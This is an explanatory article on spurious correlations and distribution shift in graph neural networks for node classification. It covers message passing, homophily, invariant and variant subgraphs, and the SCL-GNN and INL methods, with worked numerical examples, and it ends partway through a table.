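# Spurious correlations in graph neural networks: separating the variant and invariant parts of a node's neighbourhood

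## Predicting node labels from a graph, and what changes between training and use

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that predicts a label for a node in a network from the node itself and the nodes around it. For example, it might predict a paper's topic from its text and citations, or a protein's function from the proteins it interacts with. These models often do well on data that resemble their training data but lose accuracy on other data. Part of the loss comes from spurious correlations, which are statistical links between an input pattern and the label that hold in the training data but not outside it. One remedy is to try to split each node's neighbourhood into a part whose relation to the label is stable and a part whose relation changes from one setting to another.

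### A citation network as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join pairs of them. In a citation network the nodes are papers, and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. A standard example is ogbn-arxiv, a dataset in the *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a public collection of graphs for machine learning. It has 169,343 computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv and 1,166,243 citations among them. Each node has features, here a list of 128 numbers, which is the average of the numerical representations of the words in the paper's title and abstract. The label is one of 40 subject areas, such as machine learning or operating systems. Authors and arXiv's moderators assign the labels by hand.

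Node classification means predicting the labels of some nodes after training on the labels of others. In ogbn-arxiv, the training papers date from 2017 or earlier and the test papers from 2019 or later, because a moderator would want to use such a model on new papers.

A plain neural network that reads only the 128 features labels 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a graph convolutional network (GCN), which also uses the citations, labels 71.7% correctly. The usual explanation is homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to be alike, usually in label. For example, machine learning papers mostly cite other machine learning papers. Some older methods imposed homophily by penalising different predictions for neighbouring nodes. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, objected that an edge does not necessarily mean two nodes are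 similar. Their GCN has no such penalty, but it still averages over neighbours, which suits homophilous graphs best.

### One step of message passing

A GCN builds a node's representation, a list of numbers, in layers. Each layer takes the current representations of a node and its neighbours, adds them up with fixed weights, and transforms the sum. This procedure is message passing. For all nodes at once, Kipf and Welling's update is

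$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

where row $v$ of $H^{(l)}$ is node $v$'s representation after $l$ layers and $H^{(0)}$ holds the raw features. $\tilde A$ is the table of edges (1 where two nodes connect, 0 elsewhere) with an added edge from every node to itself, $\tilde D$ holds the row sums of $\tilde A$, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node the formula reads

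$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in \{v\} \cup \text{neighbours of } v} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}}\; h_u^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right)$$

with $\tilde d_u$ equal to the number of $u$'s neighbours plus one.

Suppose a paper $v$ has three neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$, and each paper has two features, the share of its vocabulary from machine learning and the share from operating systems. Papers $v$, $a$ and $b$ have three links each. Paper $c$ is better known and has fifteen.

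| Paper | Weight | Features | Weight × features |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ itself | 1/√(4·4) = 0.25 | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) |
| $a$ | 1/√(4·4) = 0.25 | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 0) |
| $b$ | 1/√(4·4) = 0.25 | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| $c$ | 1/√(4·16) = 0.125 | (0, 0.8) | (0, 0.1) |
| Sum | | | (0.5, 0.3) |

Suppose training has produced a weight matrix whose first output is the first number minus the second, and whose second output is the second minus the first. Applying it to the sum gives (0.2, −0.2), which ReLU turns into (0.2, 0). The paper's own words favoured neither subject, but including its neighbours moved the result towards machine learning. In a full model, a last layer of this kind outputs 40 numbers, one for each subject area, and a softmax function converts them into probabilities.

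The weight on $c$ depends on how many links $c$ has. If $c$ had only three, its message would count twice as much, the sum would be (0.5, 0.4), and the output would shrink to (0.1, 0). So $v$'s representation changes as $c$ gathers citations over the years, even though $v$'s text and reference list stay the same.

Other architectures change how they average. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017) introduced GraphSAGE in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*. It draws a fixed number of neighbours at random, combines their vectors, and appends the result to the node's own vector instead of blending the two. Graph attention networks (GAT) replace the fixed weights with weights that the network computes from the vectors of the nodes at either end of an edge.

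### The ego-graph, and why nodes are not independent samples

One layer brings in information from a node's immediate neighbours. The next layer uses the neighbours' updated vectors, which already include information from their own neighbours, up to two steps away. After $L$ layers, a node's representation depends only on nodes at most $L$ steps away. Those nodes, including the central node $v$, and the edges among them form the $L$-step ego-graph of $v$, written $G_v$. (A GCN is a slight exception to this limit, because the weight on $c$ above depends on all fifteen of its links, most of which lead to papers two steps from $v$. The usual definition leaves this out.) In ogbn-arxiv, the average paper has 13.7 links and the most distant pairs of papers are about 23 steps apart, so a two-layer network uses only a small part of the graph for each prediction.

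*Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) turns one big graph into a dataset of pairs $(G_v, y_v)$, each containing a node's ego-graph and label. Invariant Node representation Learning (INL), the later method at the centre of this subject, does the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Invariant Node Representation Learning under Distribution Shifts with Multiple Latent Environments*.

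The pairs are not independent draws, even though they look like the rows of an ordinary dataset. Two papers that cite the same survey both have that survey in their ego-graphs, and neighbours share most of each other's surroundings. Message passing adds more dependence. Even if the raw features of $v$ and $a$ were unrelated, after one layer each vector would contain some of both nodes' features. Tai, Zou and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, proved for a simplified GCN with independent random features that a measure of similarity between node vectors rises with every layer. Part of that rise occurs only because the vectors grow longer, since the simplified layer sums over neighbours without dividing by degree. Even so, the roughly 91,000 training papers in ogbn-arxiv carry less information than 91,000 unrelated documents would.

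Wu and Li and their co-workers handle the problem with an assumption. Given its ego-graph, they suppose, a node's label does not depend on anything else in the graph, so the probability of all the labels factors into a product:

$$P(Y \mid G) = \prod_v P(y_v \mid G_v)$$

The ego-graphs can overlap to any extent, as long as each one contains everything relevant to its own label. This condition is plausible for citations but not exact. Two papers by the same authors may end up in the same category because of the authors' habits, which appear in neither the abstract nor the reference list.

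### Environments and shifts

An environment is a group of nodes whose data arose under the same conditions. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which set much of the vocabulary, includes places, times, measuring circumstances and experimental interventions among these conditions. The environment might be the species in a protein network or the publication period in a citation network. For example, *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) treats papers from before 2008, from 2004 to 2008 and from after 2010 as separate domains, each drawn from a different bibliographic database. Most graphs have no record of which environment each node belongs to, and even when publication years are known, it is a guess that the year is the grouping that matters.

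A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. The joint probability of input and label factors as $P(X, Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X)$, so the difference can be in either factor. *GOOD* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of shifts on graphs, defines these two kinds of shift as follows.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing, $P^{\text{train}}(X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(X)$, but the relation between input and label stays the same, $P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) = P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$. For example, recent papers might have longer reference lists and newer vocabulary than older ones, while a paper with the same text and citations would have received the same subject area in either period. Gui and colleagues produce this shift by sorting papers by publication year, or by number of links,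 and training and testing on different ranges.

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, so that $P^{\text{train}}(Y \mid X) \neq P^{\text{test}}(Y \mid X)$. For example, a paper that mostly cites work on image recognition might be nearly certain to have the label "computer vision" in one decade, but fit "robotics" just as well in the next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) point to this mechanism in *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, where citation relations between fields change as interests change. Their main example is from particle physics, where the best guess about a particle with a given set of neighbours depends on how many collisions happened at once, so no single rule from neighbourhood to label is right everywhere. Strictly defined, concept shift also keeps $P(X)$ fixed, but Gui and colleagues found that they could not create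 it on graphs without changing $P(X)$ as well.

Real splits mix covariate shift and concept shift, and labelling a split as one or the other is partly a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues computed an index of how much the pattern of links between classes differs from one domain to another. It was 1.0 and 1.2 for two splits of the arXiv papers by time, 2.6 for a split by number of links, and 7.4 between two citation networks from different databases, ACM and DBLP. A split by year that one benchmark classifies as covariate shift may therefore include some concept shift too.

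The answer also depends on what counts as the input. If $X$ is only a paper's own text, its relation to the label may be stable even when the relation between the whole ego-graph and the label changes. Tai and colleagues argue that this can happen only when the features of different nodes depend on one another. However, they assume in their proof that a neighbour's features are uninformative about the label whenever features are independent, which is not always true. For example, suppose each paper's only feature is an independent coin flip, and its label matches its neighbour's flip in one network and is the opposite in the other. A paper's own flip doesn't help predict its label in either network, yet the rule linking neighbourhood to label has reversed.

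### Ordinary training and the worst environment

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the predictor $f$ with the smallest average loss over the training nodes:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{|V_{\text{tr}}|} \sum_{v \in V_{\text{tr}}} \ell\big(f(G_v), y_v\big)$$

Here $V_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training nodes and $\ell$ is a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The formula does not include environments explicitly, but we can rewrite it using the risk $R^e(f)$, the average loss over the nodes of environment $e$. ERM minimises the average of the $R^e(f)$, weighted by the number of training nodes in each environment, so a large environment can outweigh a small one.

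The goal that Arjovsky, Wu and Li and their colleagues all adopt, in slightly different notation, is

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \; R^e(f)$$

One way to choose a predictor is to measure each candidate's error in the environment where it does worst, and pick the candidate for which that error is lowest. Suppose 90% of the training papers come from one period and 10% from another. Predictor A errs on 5% of the papers in the large group and 45% in the small one, for an average of 9%. Predictor B errs on 12% in both. A has the lower average error, but this rule picks B because its worst error is 12% rather than 45%. Whether B is the better choice depends on the data the model will be used on. If that data is known to resemble the large group, A is more accurate.

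The problem is hard because $\mathcal{E}$ includes environments absent from the training data, such as next year's papers. Minimising the largest risk over the *training* environments does not solve this. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution to that minimisation is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so it can rely on the same unstable patterns as ERM. The set $\mathcal{E}$ must also be restricted so that something stays the same across environments, because otherwise labels in a new environment could follow any rule.

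### Invariant and variant parts, for nodes and for molecules

INL assumes that part of a node's ego-graph, the invariant subgraph, has the same relation to the label in every environment. This subgraph consists of edges and features, and Li and colleagues also require it to be sufficient, meaning that it predicts the label up to random noise. The variant subgraph is everything else. For a paper on neural networks, the invariant subgraph might hold the technical terms in the abstract and the citations to methods the paper builds on, while the variant subgraph might hold customary citations to work that was famous that year. No dataset marks citations this way, so methods such as INL learn masks, weights between 0 and 1 on edges and features, to separate the two subgraphs. Discarding the variant subgraph makes predictions less accurate in environments where it would have helped. Li and colleagues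 accept this because nobody can tell in advance whether a new environment will be one of those.

Much of this thinking came from graph-level tasks, which assign one label to a whole graph. For example, each graph might be a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and the label might be whether the molecule inhibits HIV replication. The *Open Graph Benchmark*'s HIV dataset has 41,127 molecules with an average of 25.5 atoms each. The network pools the vectors of all the atoms in a molecule into one vector before it predicts the label. Each molecule is a separate sample that belongs to one environment, such as a family of molecules with the same structural core, and the invariant subgraph is a fragment of that molecule.

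In a node-level task, the samples overlap. The same citation can appear in the ego-graphs of many papers, and it may be informative for one and incidental for another. Wu and colleagues account for this by letting a node's influence vary between central nodes, depending on its position. Papers from several environments also cite one another within the same graph, so environments mix within a single ego-graph. Often the whole graph is the only training data.

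## Why graph networks pick up patterns that hold in only part of a graph

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training labels, and its loss has no term for whether a pattern holds across the whole graph. A variant pattern therefore gets weight whenever it holds information about those labels that the invariant pattern lacks. A small regression problem shows how large that weight can become and how much error it causes in other parts of the graph.

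### Four neighbours and a regional offset

Give each node a label $y$, here a number, and an invariant feature $x$, with

$$y = x + n$$

where $n$ is random noise of variance 1. The best prediction from $x$ alone is $x$ itself. Its mean squared error is 1.00 in every region, because the noise has the same size everywhere. Suppose also that a node's neighbours share its label, and that each neighbour $u$ carries a variant feature

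$$s_u = y + e + \varepsilon_u$$

The noise $\varepsilon_u$ has variance 1 and is independent across neighbours. The offset $e$ has a single value within each region of the graph, and $e = 0$ in the region that supplies the training labels. In a citation network, $s$ might be a citation index and $e$ the amount by which every index from one period is inflated.

One layer of message passing averages the features of, say, four neighbours. The average $\bar s$ equals $y + e$ plus noise of variance 1/4, because averaging four independent errors divides their variance by four. In the training region the network therefore has two estimates of $y$ that are right on average: $x$, with error variance 1, and $\bar s$, with error variance 1/4. The smallest error comes from weighting each estimate by one over its variance, a ratio of 1 to 4:

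$$\hat y = 0.2\,x + 0.8\,\bar s$$

The training error is $0.2^2 \times 1 + 0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.20$, a fifth of the error from using $x$ alone. More training nodes from the same region would only bring the learned weights closer to 0.2 and 0.8.

In a region where $e = 3$, every prediction from the same predictor is too high by $0.8 \times 3 = 2.4$, which raises the squared error by $2.4^2 = 5.76$, to 5.96. Predicting from $x$ alone still gives a squared error of 1.00.

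With $d$ neighbours in place of four, the weight on the variant average is $d/(d+1)$ and the training error is $1/(d+1)$.

| Neighbours averaged | Weight on $\bar s$ | Error in the training region | Error where $e = 3$ | Offset beyond which $x$ alone is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.96 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 7.39 | 1.05 |

Averaging cancels the noise, because each neighbour's error is independent, but not the offset, which all the neighbours share. So message passing makes the variant feature look more precise during training, and the predictor relies on it more. Someone who chose the number of neighbours by accuracy on held-out nodes from the training region would pick nine, which is the worst choice for the other region.

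Averaging also gives weight to patterns that are too weak to matter in a single neighbour. If each $s_u$ had noise of variance 9, one neighbour would get a weight of 0.10. The average of nine such neighbours would have noise of variance 1 and get a weight of 0.50, and the average paper in ogbn-arxiv has more than nine neighbours.

Including some nodes from the other region in the training data helps only partly. If a tenth of the training nodes have $e = 3$, the weights still sum to 1, and the predictor has no constant term, the best weights are about 0.53 on $x$ and 0.47 on $\bar s$. The error is 0.34 in the large region and 2.29 in the small one, which is still more than twice the error $x$ alone would give there.

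Li and colleagues prove a similar result with a linear model inspired by one from Wu and colleagues. Their model has variant edges as well as variant features, and so four weights, one for each pairing of an invariant or variant feature with an invariant or variant edge. The ideal predictor has a weight of 1 on invariant features that arrive over invariant edges and 0 on the rest. Ordinary training instead gives the variant feature these two weights, the first over invariant edges and the second over variant ones:

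$$\theta_2 = \frac{\mu^S}{2(\mu^S - \mu^I)}, \qquad \theta_4 = \frac{-\mu^I}{2(\mu^S - \mu^I)}$$

Here $\mu^I$ and $\mu^S$ are the average environment offsets among the neighbours on invariant and variant edges. The two weights always add up to one half, and they combine so that the offsets cancel on the training graph and do not affect the training loss. Their sum equals the weight in the one-neighbour row of the table because the proof keeps the variance of the averaged noise at 1 however many neighbours there are. The proof therefore leaves out the extra reliance that comes from averaging.

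### Where regional patterns come from

The offset in the example is in the neighbours' features, but regional patterns can also come from the edges and from the mix of labels among a node's neighbours. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) names two sources of shift for node-level tasks: node features that correlate with the environment, and the distribution of labels in the neighbourhood, which changes the average that message passing computes. It also proves that the invariance penalties IRM and V-REx can leave variant features in a model.

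Li and colleagues give the citation index as an example of a variant node feature. Suppose one subject is fashionable for a few years and its papers collect citations quickly. A high index is then evidence that a paper belongs to that subject, but in later years it may be evidence for another subject.

Their example of variant edges is citations among the highly cited papers of one period, illustrated with a single artificial intelligence paper from ogbn-arxiv. The edges that their method marks as invariant lead to other papers on artificial intelligence, while the ones it marks as variant lead to highly cited papers from other subject areas that appeared in the same year. A paper on information retrieval cites the same famous papers, so a classifier that had linked those citations to artificial intelligence could mislabel it. The node was hand-picked, so it mainly illustrates the mechanism.

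Variant edges and variant features are hard to tell apart after message passing, because an edge to a famous paper also brings in that paper's features. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022), which deals mainly with graph-level tasks, makes this point about shifts that affect structure and features together. The structure and feature shifts mix in the learned vectors, which can make it difficult or even impossible for a network to generalise after ordinary training. Li and colleagues include both variant edges and variant features in their synthetic graphs.

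A node's local homophily, the fraction of its neighbours that share its label, varies a great deal within a single graph. *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) reports an average of 0.635 for the citation graph ogbn-arxiv, but values below 0.25 for 17.9% of its papers. Local homophily can also differ between the training and test nodes of one graph. *Leveraging Invariant Principle for Heterophilic Graph Structure Distribution Shifts* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in Squirrel, a benchmark graph of linked Wikipedia pages, the training nodes tend to have higher local homophily than the test nodes.

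### What an unusual neighbourhood does to the average

If all of a node's neighbours share its label, averaging their features helps. *Uplifting Message Passing Neural Network with Graph Original Information* (2022) shows this for two classes whose features scatter around different means. Averaging over $d$ neighbours keeps the mean of the node's class and divides the variance by $d$. When only half the neighbours share the node's label, the averages for both classes have the same mean, so the neighbours' features no longer separate the classes.

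A node with still fewer same-label neighbours is worse off. Suppose features centre on +1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2, and most nodes have 80% of their neighbours in their own class. The neighbourhood average is then about +0.6 for a typical class 1 node and −0.6 for a typical class 2 node. A class 1 node with only 20% of its neighbours in its own class also averages about −0.6, and more neighbours would only tighten its average around that value, which is typical of the other class. This is the same regional offset, now produced by the neighbours' labels. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove the general version, in which nodes of one class with common and uncommon neighbourhoods have the same feature distribution before averaging but different means afterwards.

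Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), in *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, derive what a trained network does with such a node. They take a one-layer linear network that adds a node's features to those of its neighbours, and fit it to nodes with $d$ neighbours and homophily $h$. For a test node of class 1 whose local homophily is $h + \alpha$, the scores for the two classes are

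$$\left(1 + b\,\alpha,\; -b\,\alpha\right), \qquad b = \frac{d}{1 + d(2h - 1)}$$

With ten neighbours and $h = 0.9$, $b$ is 1.11. A node with local homophily 0.2 has $\alpha = -0.7$ and scores of 0.22 for its own class and 0.78 for the other, so the network misclassifies it. The prediction flips when local homophily falls below $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{2d}$, which is 0.45 here and does not depend on $h$. In a homophilous graph, the fitted network predicts the majority class among the node and its neighbours. In a strongly heterophilous graph, where most edges join different classes, $b$ is negative and the network predicts the minority class, so it misclassifies nodes with many same-label neighbours.

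Loveland and colleagues also analyse a network that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' and find that it is usually less sensitive to $\alpha$. The separation helps most in graphs with mixed homophily. For ten neighbours and $h = 0.9$, their formula gives a coefficient of 1.23, slightly worse than the 1.11 without the separation.

Their experiments on real graphs fit the theory. On the homophilous graphs Cora and Coauthor-CS, they compared the F1 score of each graph network with that of an MLP, a plain neural network that ignores edges. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The graph networks' advantage was nearly 0.6 smaller on nodes whose local homophily was far from typical than on nodes with typical local homophily, and the MLP did better on those atypical nodes.

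Mao and colleagues trained only on nodes with the common neighbourhood pattern, then tested on nodes with the uncommon one. GCN accuracy fell from 89.18% on a random split to 51.04% on PubMed, a citation network of medical papers, and from 72.99% to 34.94% on ogbn-arxiv. The MLP, which ignores citations, did better than the GCN on PubMed (68.38%) but slightly worse on ogbn-arxiv (33.17%).

### Low homophily or rarity?

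These results leave two explanations open. In a homophilous graph, nodes with few same-label neighbours are also rare. The network might fail on them because their neighbourhoods are misleading, or because the training data has too few of them, as happens with any under-represented group.

Ness and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rarity from that of low homophily. They registered their analysis plan in July 2026, before running the experiments. They trained six graph networks and an MLP on two homophilous and three heterophilous graphs, with 30 runs for each combination. The rare nodes have the lowest local homophily in the homophilous graphs and the highest in the heterophilous ones. The models should therefore do badly on rare nodes in both kinds of graph if rarity is the problem, but only in the homophilous graphs if low homophily is.

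The tail gap is the F1 score on the whole test set minus the F1 score on the rare group, both averaged over classes. A positive gap means the model does worse on the rare group. The gaps below are also adjusted for the rare group having a different share of difficult classes.

| Graph | Average local homophily | Rare group | MLP gap | GCN gap | GraphSAGE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.792 | below 0.25 (13.7% of nodes) | 0.197 | 0.364 | 0.350 |
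| ogbn-arxiv | 0.635 | below 0.25 (17.9%) | 0.106 | 0.350 | 0.366 |
| Roman-empire | 0.046 | 0.5 and above (4.5%) | −0.022 | −0.096 | 0.106 |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.376 | 0.75 and above (12.0%) | −0.185 | −0.509 | −0.324 |
| arxiv-year | 0.289 | 0.75 and above (12.9%) | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.001 |

Rarity alone doesn't predict how well models perform on a node. They perform much worse on rare nodes with low homophily in both homophilous graphs. On rare nodes with high homophily, they perform far better than average in Amazon-ratings and slightly worse or about the same in arxiv-year, with no consistent pattern in Roman-empire.

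The MLP does not use edges, yet its gap on PubMed is more than half the GCN's, so part of the difficulty must lie in the nodes' own features. Perhaps a paper that mostly cites another field also reads like a paper from that field. The GCN's additional gap, 0.167 on PubMed and 0.244 on ogbn-arxiv, is a better estimate of what message passing adds than its full gap.

Ness and colleagues also changed the graphs while keeping the trained GCN and GraphSAGE models fixed. They rewired the edges of rare nodes to move each node's local homophily one neighbour closer to the graph's average, without changing its number of links. A control graph received the same number of random changes, which left those nodes' homophily unchanged. On PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, the rewiring made rare nodes more homophilous and the scores rose. On arxiv-year, which is the ogbn-arxiv graph with publication year as the label,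 it made them less homophilous and the scores fell, even though the nodes had become more typical of their graph. This is the clearest evidence against the rarity explanation, although it covers only three graphs and two models.

Rarity still matters when it is extreme. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, GCN accuracy also fell on two heterophilous graphs where the test nodes were the homophilous ones, from 58.09% to 32.13% on Squirrel and from 75.09% to 43.35% on Chameleon. But Mao and colleagues trained only on nodes with the majority pattern, whereas Ness and colleagues' training sets included a few thousand of the rare nodes, in roughly their natural proportion.

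Ness and colleagues also tested whether averaging destroys the information that a rare node's label depends on. They froze each network's message-passing layers and retrained only what follows them, using a loss that puts more weight on whichever homophily group currently has the highest error. On PubMed, the GCN's F1 score on rare nodes was 0.512 after ordinary training. Retraining the last linear layer raised it to 0.537, retraining the whole classification head (the layers after message passing) raised it to 0.620, and retraining the entire network raised it to 0.634. Of the 17 combinations of model and graph with clear enough results to compare, retraining the head achieved more than 70% of the improvement from full retraining in 13, and retraining the last layer alone did so in eight.

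So the frozen representation often contains what the classifier needs, but ordinary training weights it badly. This fits the regression example, where $x$ is available but gets a weight of 0.2. However, scores on the remaining nodes often fell as scores on the rare ones rose. The recovery is also hard to turn into a method, because the groups depend on the true labels of all the neighbours, including test nodes.

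Researchers disagree about whether local homophily should count as an environment. Yang and colleagues treat nodes with different neighbour patterns as belonging to different environments within one graph. Mao and colleagues object that the pattern is part of the task, because the correct rule from neighbourhood to label differs between homophilous and heterophilous nodes, so there may be no single invariant rule to find. The objection is strong if the model sees only the neighbourhood average, since in the example above −0.6 means class 1 for some nodes and class 2 for others. It is weaker if the node's own features or more distant neighbours show which kind of node it is. Mao and colleagues' own results on PubMed suggest this weaker case, since GCNII, a deeper graph network, reached 67.76% on the uncommon nodes, compared with 51.04% for the GCN.

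### SCL-GNN: penalising suspicious correlations during training

Retraining the head needs groups that nobody can observe in practice. *SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) proposes a way to reduce bad weights without groups or environments.

In one example, the nodes of an academic network are researchers, the edges are collaborations, and the label is whether a researcher specialises in AI. The fields of a researcher's collaborators are a stable guide to the label. In the training data, being a student also happens to correlate with specialising in AI. A model might then mislabel an industry researcher who works with one AI expert and one engineer because that researcher lacks the "student" attribute. This can happen even if the training and test data come from the same distribution. In an industry setting with no students, the error becomes systematic.

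Zhang and Dai argue from this that graph networks exploit weak statistical links between features and labels even when those links are unreliable. They describe this as a finding of their analysis but report no experiment that measures it on its own. The regression example gives some independent support. Ordinary training puts some weight on any feature that adds even a little information, and averaging over neighbours increases that weight.

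The remedy compares two quantities for each node. One is the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between a node's representation and the class scores that the network gives it. To estimate it from $m$ samples, one computes how similar every pair is in representation, in a matrix $U$, and how similar every pair is in class scores, in a matrix $V$. Then

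$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(m-1)^2}\,\text{tr}(U P V P)$$

where $P$ is a matrix that subtracts averages and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The value is high when pairs that are alike in one respect are also alike in the other. The second quantity comes from Grad-CAM, a method for explaining predictions. It is the average gradient of the class scores with respect to the representation, or how much the scores would move if the representation changed slightly. The penalty is

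$$\mathcal{L}_S = \sum_v \max\left(0,\; \text{HSIC}_v - \text{gradient}_v\right)$$

with HSIC rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and Dai regard a correlation as spurious when the dependence is high and the gradient is low, meaning that the representation and the prediction move together although the prediction barely responds to the representation.

Training has two levels. At the lower level, the graph network minimises its usual classification loss. At the upper level, a second module adjusts the network's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_S$, using both labelled and unlabelled nodes. Solving the lower problem fully at every step would be slow, so the method takes a single gradient step there and uses an approximate gradient for the upper level. Merging the two levels into one loss made training converge faster but led to overfitting.

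This penalty may not target variant features, since nothing in it refers to environments or stability. Suppose we apply the criterion to each input of the regression example separately. When $x$ varies widely, both $x$ and $\bar s$ depend strongly on the prediction, but the gradient is 0.8 for $\bar s$ and 0.2 for $x$. The criterion would then rate $x$, the invariant feature, as more likely to be spurious. It may work better on the weak, incidental correlations that Zhang and Dai have in mind than on a variant pattern that is highly predictive in training.

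Their experiments cover four graphs. For Cora and Pubmed, they generated artificial variant features. They split the arXiv papers by year, training on 2005–2016 and testing on papers as late as 2019–2020, and split Amazon products by sales rank, training on the top 20%. Only 15% of the nodes in the training period or group were used for training. The closest competitor was CaNet, from *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (2024). It infers an artificial environment for each node at each layer and uses it to choose among several sets of message-passing weights. The table gives accuracy in percent with a GCN as the underlying network, first on test nodes like the training nodes and then on the most distant group.

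| Graph | CaNet, similar nodes | CaNet, distant nodes | SCL-GNN, similar nodes | SCL-GNN, distant nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.25 | 93.89 | 97.14 | 95.03 |
| Pubmed | 96.13 | 88.49 | 97.24 | 91.56 |
| Arxiv | 62.52 | 56.12 | 63.74 | 60.89 |
| Products | 85.61 | 75.51 | 88.04 | 80.07 |

SCL-GNN came first in every column, and with a graph attention network as the base it did so again. On the arXiv papers it lost 2.85 points between the similar and distant groups, while CaNet lost 6.40. (Zhang and Dai's text puts the gains over CaNet on the newest papers at 5.77 and 7.13 points for the two base networks, but the accuracies they list differ by 4.77 and 4.76.)

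The results are hard to interpret for two reasons. They include no row for a plain GCN or graph attention network after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much of the original loss the penalty removes. Zhang and Dai also describe the upper level as fine-tuning with unobserved out-of-distribution samples, but define its nodes as everything outside the test set. If SCL-GNN used unlabelled nodes from the shifted groups, it had information unavailable to a method trained only on the original region.

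They also found that, in the fine-tuned GCN on Cora and Arxiv, the median weight was lower on the variant features than on the clean ones, as they had hoped. The weights on the variant features were also more spread out, which they took as a sign of reliable mitigation. A simpler explanation is that the penalty shrank many of those weights and left some large.

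## Splitting a node's neighbourhood with learned masks

SCL-GNN discourages a network from relying on correlations that may be spurious, but it does not mark the edges or features responsible. INL tries to mark them with weights between 0 and 1. It predicts the label from the weighted graph and treats the rest as the variant subgraph.

### The two assumptions behind the split

Li and colleagues describe the split as a function $\Psi$ that takes an ego-graph $G_v$ and returns part of it. They assume that an ideal version, $\Psi^*$, exists and has two properties. The first is invariance. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$,

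$$P^{e}\big(y \mid \Psi^*(G_v)\big) = P^{e'}\big(y \mid \Psi^*(G_v)\big)$$

If two papers have the same invariant subgraph, they are equally likely to be machine learning papers, even if one dates from 2010 and the other from 2020. The second property is sufficiency:

$$y = w^*\big(g^*(\Psi^*(G_v))\big) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \perp G_v$$

Here $g^*$ turns the invariant subgraph into a vector, $w^*$ turns that vector into a label, and $\epsilon$ is random noise independent of the ego-graph. The invariant subgraph therefore determines the label apart from this noise.

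Invariance alone is not enough, because an empty subgraph is invariant whenever the classes occur in the same proportions in every environment. The sufficiency condition excludes this subgraph, which is useless for prediction.

Taken literally, though, the sufficiency condition is too strong for this problem. If the noise is independent of the whole ego-graph, the variant part holds no information about the label that the invariant part lacks. The best predictor from the full ego-graph would then ignore the variant part, and the full ego-graph would satisfy both conditions as well as $\Psi^*$ does. The regression with four neighbours violates the condition. Its noise $n$ is part of $y$, and each neighbour's feature is $y$ plus an offset and more noise, so the neighbours' features contain $n$. Li and colleagues' linear model violates it in the same way, because it generates the variant feature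 from the label. Both examples satisfy a weaker condition, that the noise is independent of the invariant subgraph.

*Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses names from earlier work for these two cases. Invariant features are fully informative if the variant part adds no information about the label once they are known, and partially informative if it does. The invariant features in the regression example are partially informative, which is why more training data does not help there. In the fully informative case, a network relies on the variant part only because it has not learned the true rule, perhaps because the variant pattern is easier to learn. Li and colleagues' theory of why ordinary training fails uses the partially informative case, but their synthetic graphs are fully informative, because a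 randomly initialised GCN produces the labels from the original features and edges before the variant ones are added.

### How INL computes its masks

INL starts with the edges. A two-layer graph network reads the features and links and gives every node $u$ a vector $z_u$, with 32 numbers on the small synthetic graphs and 128 on ogbn-arxiv. The weight on the edge between $u$ and $u'$ is

$$M_{u,u'} = \text{sigmoid}\left(z_u^\top z_{u'}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

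The dot product $z_u^\top z_{u'}$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions, and the sigmoid maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose three linked papers have the vectors $z_v = (1, 1)$, $z_a = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $z_b = (-1.5, 0.5)$.

| Edge | Dot product | Invariant weight | Variant weight |
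|---|---|---|---|
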